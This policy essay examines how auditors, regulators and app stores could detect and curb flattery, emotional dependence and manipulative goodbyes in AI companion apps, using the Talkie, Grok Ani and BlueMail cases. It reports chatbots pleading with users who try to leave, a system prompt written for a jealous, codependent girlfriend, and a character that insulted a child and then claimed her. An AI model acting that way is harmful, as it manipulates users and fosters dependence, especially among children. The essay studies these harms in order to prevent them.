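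Sampling for dependence needs a different design, because an auditor sampling from all users would need about 110,000 people per period to detect a rise from 0.15 to 0.20 percent. OpenAI's research found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group. If, to use invented figures, 5 percent of the heaviest users show signs of dependence and an update raises that to 7 percent, the auditor would need only about 2,200 of them per period (7.84 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] / 0.02²). The sample can be smaller because the behaviour is more common in this group. The results would describe only heavy users, and the auditor should say so when publishing them.

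Private conversations need strong protection. An automated judge can do most of the scoring inside the company's system, so that only totals leave it. The auditor still has to read some conversations to check the judge, and these should come from users who have agreed to have their chats read. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, so the auditor should compare the judge's average scores for the two groups.

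After a rise of 5 points or more that chance can't explain, the company would have 14 days to reverse the change or publish its reasons for keeping it. Meanwhile, the auditor would read the A/B test report and the launch decision, then state publicly whether the company had measured flattery and whether the more flattering version had kept more users. After any fix, the auditor would repeat the original measurement. The regulator would fine companies for missing log entries, destroyed records and false statements to the auditor, but not for flattery itself, so courts wouldn't have to decide how much praise an adult may receive.

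Most companion apps are too small to meet all these requirements. Their makers could still keep the same change log and stored evidence, which cost little. Each month, the regulator could run a short test on a random selection of these apps to check how they respond when users say goodbye or try to cancel. The maker of any app that failed would then have to pay for a full audit.

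## App store rules

A small companion company can often ignore a regulator in a country where it has no office, but it can't easily do without Apple's App Store and Google Play. The app stores offer almost 500 AI companion apps, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. Apple and Google can each remove an app within a day without going to court. They can therefore force a correction faster than any authority, but they know much less about whether an app needs correcting.

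### Why review at launch misses drift

A developer submitting an app to either store uploads the program, describes it and answers a questionnaire about its content, such as how often it shows violence or sex. The answers determine the age rating. Apple has had five age categories since July 2025, according to PPC Land, and Google Play turns one set of answers into different ratings for different countries. Staff and automated tools then check the app against the store's rules. In 2019, CNBC reported that Apple's reviewers had quotas of 50 to 100 apps a day, which would leave five to ten minutes for each. Once the app is available, the store relies heavily on complaints. If it upholds a complaint, it can change the rating, refuse updates or remove the app.

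A few minutes of testing may be enough to find pornography in an app, but not to learn how a character behaves after two weeks of conversation. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, whatever protected ChatGPT's users from GPT-4o's worst replies had stopped working by about turn 15.

Even a thorough review would go out of date. The app a reviewer approves contains the menus and the chat window, but the model usually runs on the company's servers. The company can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt or expand the memory without submitting anything to the store. Apple forbids apps to download code that changes their features after review, but this rule doesn't stop a company from changing the model, because the app only receives different text.

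In 2023, the developer of BlueMail, an email app, submitted an update that used ChatGPT to help write emails. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older App Store* (2023) reports that Apple refused the update unless the developer raised the app's age rating from 4 to 17 or added content filtering. Apple could object because the developer had submitted the new feature for review. If BlueMail had already included ChatGPT and OpenAI had made the model more flattering, Apple would have had no update to review.

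App stores process many of the payments, so unlike journalists and academics, they can see cancellations, refund requests and how much the heaviest spenders pay. If cancellations of a companion app halved in a week when its developer had announced no change, a store would have good reason to test the app. Billing records alone couldn't prove that flattery caused the drop, because the app might have improved in other ways.

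### What Apple's and Google's rules cover

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy applies to any app in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. Developers must prevent content that exploits children or enables deception. Google's examples of violations include content that encourages self-harm, content that facilitates bullying, and apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". Neither the policy nor Google's explanation of it mentions flattery, emotional dependence, or tactics that prolong use. A chatbot that praised every business plan probably wouldn't break the rules, though one that praised someone for starving themselves would, because of the danger.

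The policy also requires developers to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. These reports go to the developer, not to Google, so a company could receive thousands of complaints about a clingy character before Google learned of one. Users who enjoy flattery won't report it. The policy's opening sentence lists increasing engagement as a reason developers add AI to their apps, and doesn't treat it as a risk.

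Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) contain a broader rule that might apply. The developer code of conduct says apps should never prey on users, and its list of forbidden conduct ends with "any other manipulative practices within or outside of the app". The specific examples concern money and personal data, such as tricking people into unwanted purchases. Apple could argue that a character who pleads with a user not to cancel is manipulative in the same way. The rule would be much harder to apply to a model that had become too agreeable through training on user ratings, and it doesn't define how much agreement is too much.

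Apple's recent changes mostly concern children and privacy. In November 2025 it began requiring apps to use a "verified or declared age" to limit children's access to content above the app's age rating. PPC Land reports that this applies to creators' content and to software outside the submitted program, a category that includes chatbots under Apple's guidelines. iDrop News' *Apple’s New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps* points out that the requirement also covers downloadable content, which Apple doesn't review. Developers must also get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Apple added a duty in June 2026 to ensure that children see only age-appropriate content.

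A developer could follow all these rules and still keep making an adult product more flattering. But the stores can regulate how a product works as well as its content. In August 2026, for example, Google banned developers of anonymous chat apps from targeting children and extended its age-restriction policy to anonymous and random chat. It made no similar change for AI companions. China's draft measures went further by requiring stores to check companion apps' safety assessments.

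### Talkie's removal in November 2026

Talkie is a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, with roughly 11 million monthly users across its app and website. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, and Australia's ABC News investigated it together. They collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States, then asked Apple for comment. The app disappeared from the App Store the next day, and Apple confirmed removing it worldwide because of sexual content.

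*苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes two of the families. On New Year's Eve 2024, a mother named Steph found that a character called Max had told her 12-year-old daughter she was worthless, after the girl asked for the worst insults it knew. When the girl wrote that it had made her cry, it apologised, called her beautiful and said she belonged to it. She told her mother she was almost addicted to such apps. That same month, an American mother learned that her daughters, aged 10 and 13, had been using Talkie on a second phone and deleting it after each session. The elder girl had sexual role-play with a character every day. When her mother took away her phone, she said the app felt like her only emotional support.

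Apple cited only the sexual material when it removed Talkie, so the removal doesn't show that Apple would act against an app for making people dependent. More than a year earlier, De Freitas and colleagues had reported that Talkie responded manipulatively to 57 percent of farewells. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that the investigators also saw company documents showing that users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on them.

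Apple could have found some of the problems without a leak or a grieving parent. The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026) reports that both stores listed Talkie for ages 18 and over, but Talkie itself barred only children under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, and let users declare their own age. Anyone who compared the store listing with the sign-up page could have noticed this contradiction. Before the removal, the Australian Psychological Society had also reproduced a *Herald Sun* report that Talkie suggested replies that steered users towards flirtatious or emotional conversations, a feature a reviewer could have seen within minutes.

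Apple had removed Talkie before, in 2024. Chen reported in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that the explanation at the time was unspecified "technical reasons", but Prokerala attributes the removal to objectionable content from users. MiniMax launched a new version in 2025. The conversations the two mothers found predate that version, so those chats alone can't show how it treated children.

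Google did not follow Apple at first. Talkie was still on Google Play the day before the investigation appeared, with more than 50 million downloads. Its US listing there was still rated "Teen" on 28 November, according to *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* (Kowalski, 2026). This conflicts with the reports of an 18+ rating in both stores, possibly because Google's ratings vary by country. Google's own rules allowed it to act against abuse and sexual role-play with children, so a missing policy doesn't explain its delay.

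Talkie's removal from the App Store mainly stopped new iPhone downloads and updates. People who had already installed the app could generally keep using it, and everyone else could still use the website. The removal gave MiniMax a strong reason to change Talkie, but it didn't itself change how any character talked.

### Grok's companion and the "nudify" apps

In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added Ani, an animated girlfriend, to its Grok app. Reporters found that Ani would engage in sexual conversation and appear in lingerie, although Grok's App Store rating allowed 12-year-olds to use it. Two years earlier, Apple had wanted a 17+ rating for an email app that used ChatGPT to draft messages. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, was among Grok's critics. NCOSE's *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect* accuses Apple more generally of deceptive age ratings, such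 as rating sex games as suitable for four-year-olds.

Reporters and campaigners supplied the evidence in the Grok dispute, which they could gather with just a phone. Users also obtained Ani's system prompt, which instructed the character to act as an extremely jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. The prompt is unusually direct evidence that a company designed a character around dependence, but the rating dispute was about sex. Raising the rating to 18 would have kept some children away, but the character would still have acted jealous with adults.

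"Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, are easier for a store to judge than companion apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, reported finding dozens of them in each store, and both companies removed some. San Francisco sent letters about such apps in July, and further removals followed. NCOSE says several had got into the App Store by posing as harmless photo editors. Here too, outsiders did the testing, and they could prove a violation by uploading one test picture, without having to show that the app had changed or how often it broke the rules. One flattering transcript from a companion app would tell a store far less, because the reply might be rare, deserved or part of a story the user had asked for.

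### Apple's threat to remove Facebook

The stores can also put pressure on very large companies. In October 2019, BBC reporters posing as buyers in Kuwait found people selling domestic workers through Instagram and other apps. Apple then threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from the App Store, and Facebook quickly took down content and disabled accounts. The public learned of the threat two years later from internal documents in the Facebook Files, in which Facebook staff had written that removal could have severe consequences for the business. The documents also show that Facebook had known about the problem before the BBC's inquiry.

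Apple achieved within days what Facebook's own staff had not, and it never had to carry out its threat. But AP reported in 2021 that accounts offering maids, with their ages and prices, were still easy to find. The negotiation was private, so outsiders did not know in 2019 what Facebook had promised Apple and couldn't check whether it had kept its word. If Apple made a similar threat to a chatbot company today, the public might not hear about it either.

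### Why stores hold back

App stores have limited power over companion companies because the companies can also operate on the web. ChatGPT, Character.AI and Talkie all have websites, and a company that loses its iPhone app can direct users there. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that as the most popular companion platforms became stricter, banned users moved to uncensored alternatives. One developer, Noé Campo, built the companion platform Seewa AI in three weeks. It told users their conversations were encrypted, but Campo could read every one. Strict store rules could push some of the most attached users towards products like this, so a store should consider where those users will go before it removes an app.

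Store rules are harder to enforce against the largest assistants, because removing them would anger the store's own customers. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Both apps stayed in the stores. The stores may have applied pressure privately, as Apple did in 2019, but a threat to remove ChatGPT over a modest rise in flattery would not be very believable.

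Commission income gives the stores another reason to tolerate companion apps, though probably a minor one. Indicator cites an estimate that one such app, Linky AI, made $700,000 from in-app purchases across both stores in one month. If that is what users paid, the standard 30 percent commission would be $210,000. Even if all 500 companion apps made that much every month, which is a far too generous assumption, the two stores' combined commission would be about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Apple's annual revenue alone.

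Apple and Google have more at stake in their own AI products. Google's Gemini competes with ChatGPT, and Google paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license its technology and hire its founders. Apple has built ChatGPT into Siri and agreed in January 2026 to base future versions of Siri on Gemini. A rival would have reason to distrust a flattery rule that Google wrote and enforced alone, particularly if Google never tested Gemini.

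A more basic objection is that two companies shouldn't decide how a billion people's chatbots may talk. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private stores, so a store could enforce limits on lawful speech that a US court would strike down if a state imposed them. Governments can also get around the First Amendment by pressuring the stores. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the US attorney general demanded it. A vague ban on "emotionally harmful" chatbots could give officials grounds to demand the removal of a chatbot whose politics they disliked.

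This is a good argument against letting stores judge opinions or a chatbot's general warmth, but it is weaker against a rule on specific conduct, such as obstructing a user who wants to leave. Apple and Google already remove apps under broad rules, so a precise rule with published evidence and appeals to an outside body would leave them less discretion than they have now.

### App store age-verification laws

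Several US states want app stores to check users' ages. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas followed in May. The two laws require stores to verify each account holder's age category, link a child's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the child downloads an app or makes a purchase. The store then passes the age category and consent status to the developer. California's law, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on the age that the account holder enters when setting up the device and doesn't require proof.

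These laws address a weakness that the Talkie case exposed, because a child could no longer pass as an adult just by typing in a false birthday. The American mother would have received a request each time her daughters reinstalled the app, provided the second phone was signed in to a child's account. The laws would help less if the app's rating were wrong, since a parent who trusted a "Teen" label could still let a 14-year-old download Talkie. Adults would also have to prove their age, but the laws would not protect them from flattery.

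The Utah and Texas laws could also help with drift. A developer must notify the store before making a significant change to its terms or privacy policy, and a change can count as significant if it materially alters the app's functionality or the user's experience. The store must then tell the parent and ask for consent again. Adding long-term memory to a child's companion might trigger this requirement, but a company that retrained its model without changing its terms could argue that it had nothing to report.

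The laws' future in court is uncertain. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect, and compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed. A duty to report changes to a chatbot would raise fewer free speech problems than a duty to check everyone's age, so a legislature could pass it separately.

### A rule on flattery that a store could enforce

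A store could test an app when it approves it and record the results as a baseline, which outsiders usually lack. It could then repeat the same tests for as long as the app stayed in the store. The rule below would cover any app with open-ended personal conversations, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

| Rule for developers | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| A chatbot may not plead, sulk or withhold a promised secret when a user says goodbye or tries to cancel | 200 scripted farewells a month, on new and long-standing accounts |
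| A chatbot may not discourage users from turning to friends, family or professional help | Scripted chats in which the user mentions such plans |
| Unwarranted agreement may not rise by 5 points or more after approval unless the developer publishes its reasons | 500 quarrels, each told from both sides, run at approval and every month |
| The developer must tell the store about changes to the model, system prompt or memory within a day | A sudden change in test results with no matching notice |
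| The age rating must match the minimum age for signing up | The store listing and the sign-up page |

Fictional characters could still be jealous or adoring in a story an adult had chosen. The farewell tests would begin after the user had clearly left the story. On platforms where users create the characters, the tests should cover the most popular ones.

A store would also need a threshold, so that it didn't punish a company for one odd reply. It could, for example, open an investigation when at least 20 of an app's 200 farewells are manipulative. An app that responds manipulatively 5 percent of the time would reach that threshold by chance in about 0.3 percent of months. If all 500 companion apps had that rate, the store would get one or two false alarms a month, which its staff could check by hand. An app with the 13.5 percent rate that De Freitas and colleagues found for Chai would reach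 the threshold more than nine times out of ten, and Talkie almost certainly would. For 500 apps, the farewell tests would take 100,000 short conversations a month. The quarrels would take another 500,000, because each is told from both sides, and the chats about friends, family and professional help would add more. A model judge could mark most of these conversations.

Apple and Google have their own AI products, so an outside laboratory should run the tests and should test those products in the same way. Scores from benchmark groups could help the laboratory decide what to examine first, but most come from tests run through the API and wouldn't prove what the app does. Regulators could supply evidence too. Ofcom, the UK regulator, says in its *Transparency notice* (2026) that its researchers will create accounts on services including ChatGPT, Grok and Talkie.

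The store should send the developer the failed conversations and allow 14 days for a fix or an appeal. Refusing updates would put little pressure on a developer that can change the product on its own servers, so the store should next put a warning on the listing, then suspend new subscriptions. Except where the evidence shows sexual conversations with children or encouragement of self-harm, removal should come last, because it can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. The *Herald Sun* report describes a boy in grade five who arrived at school distraught because his mother had deleted Talkie from his iPad, and with it the character he called his girlfriend.
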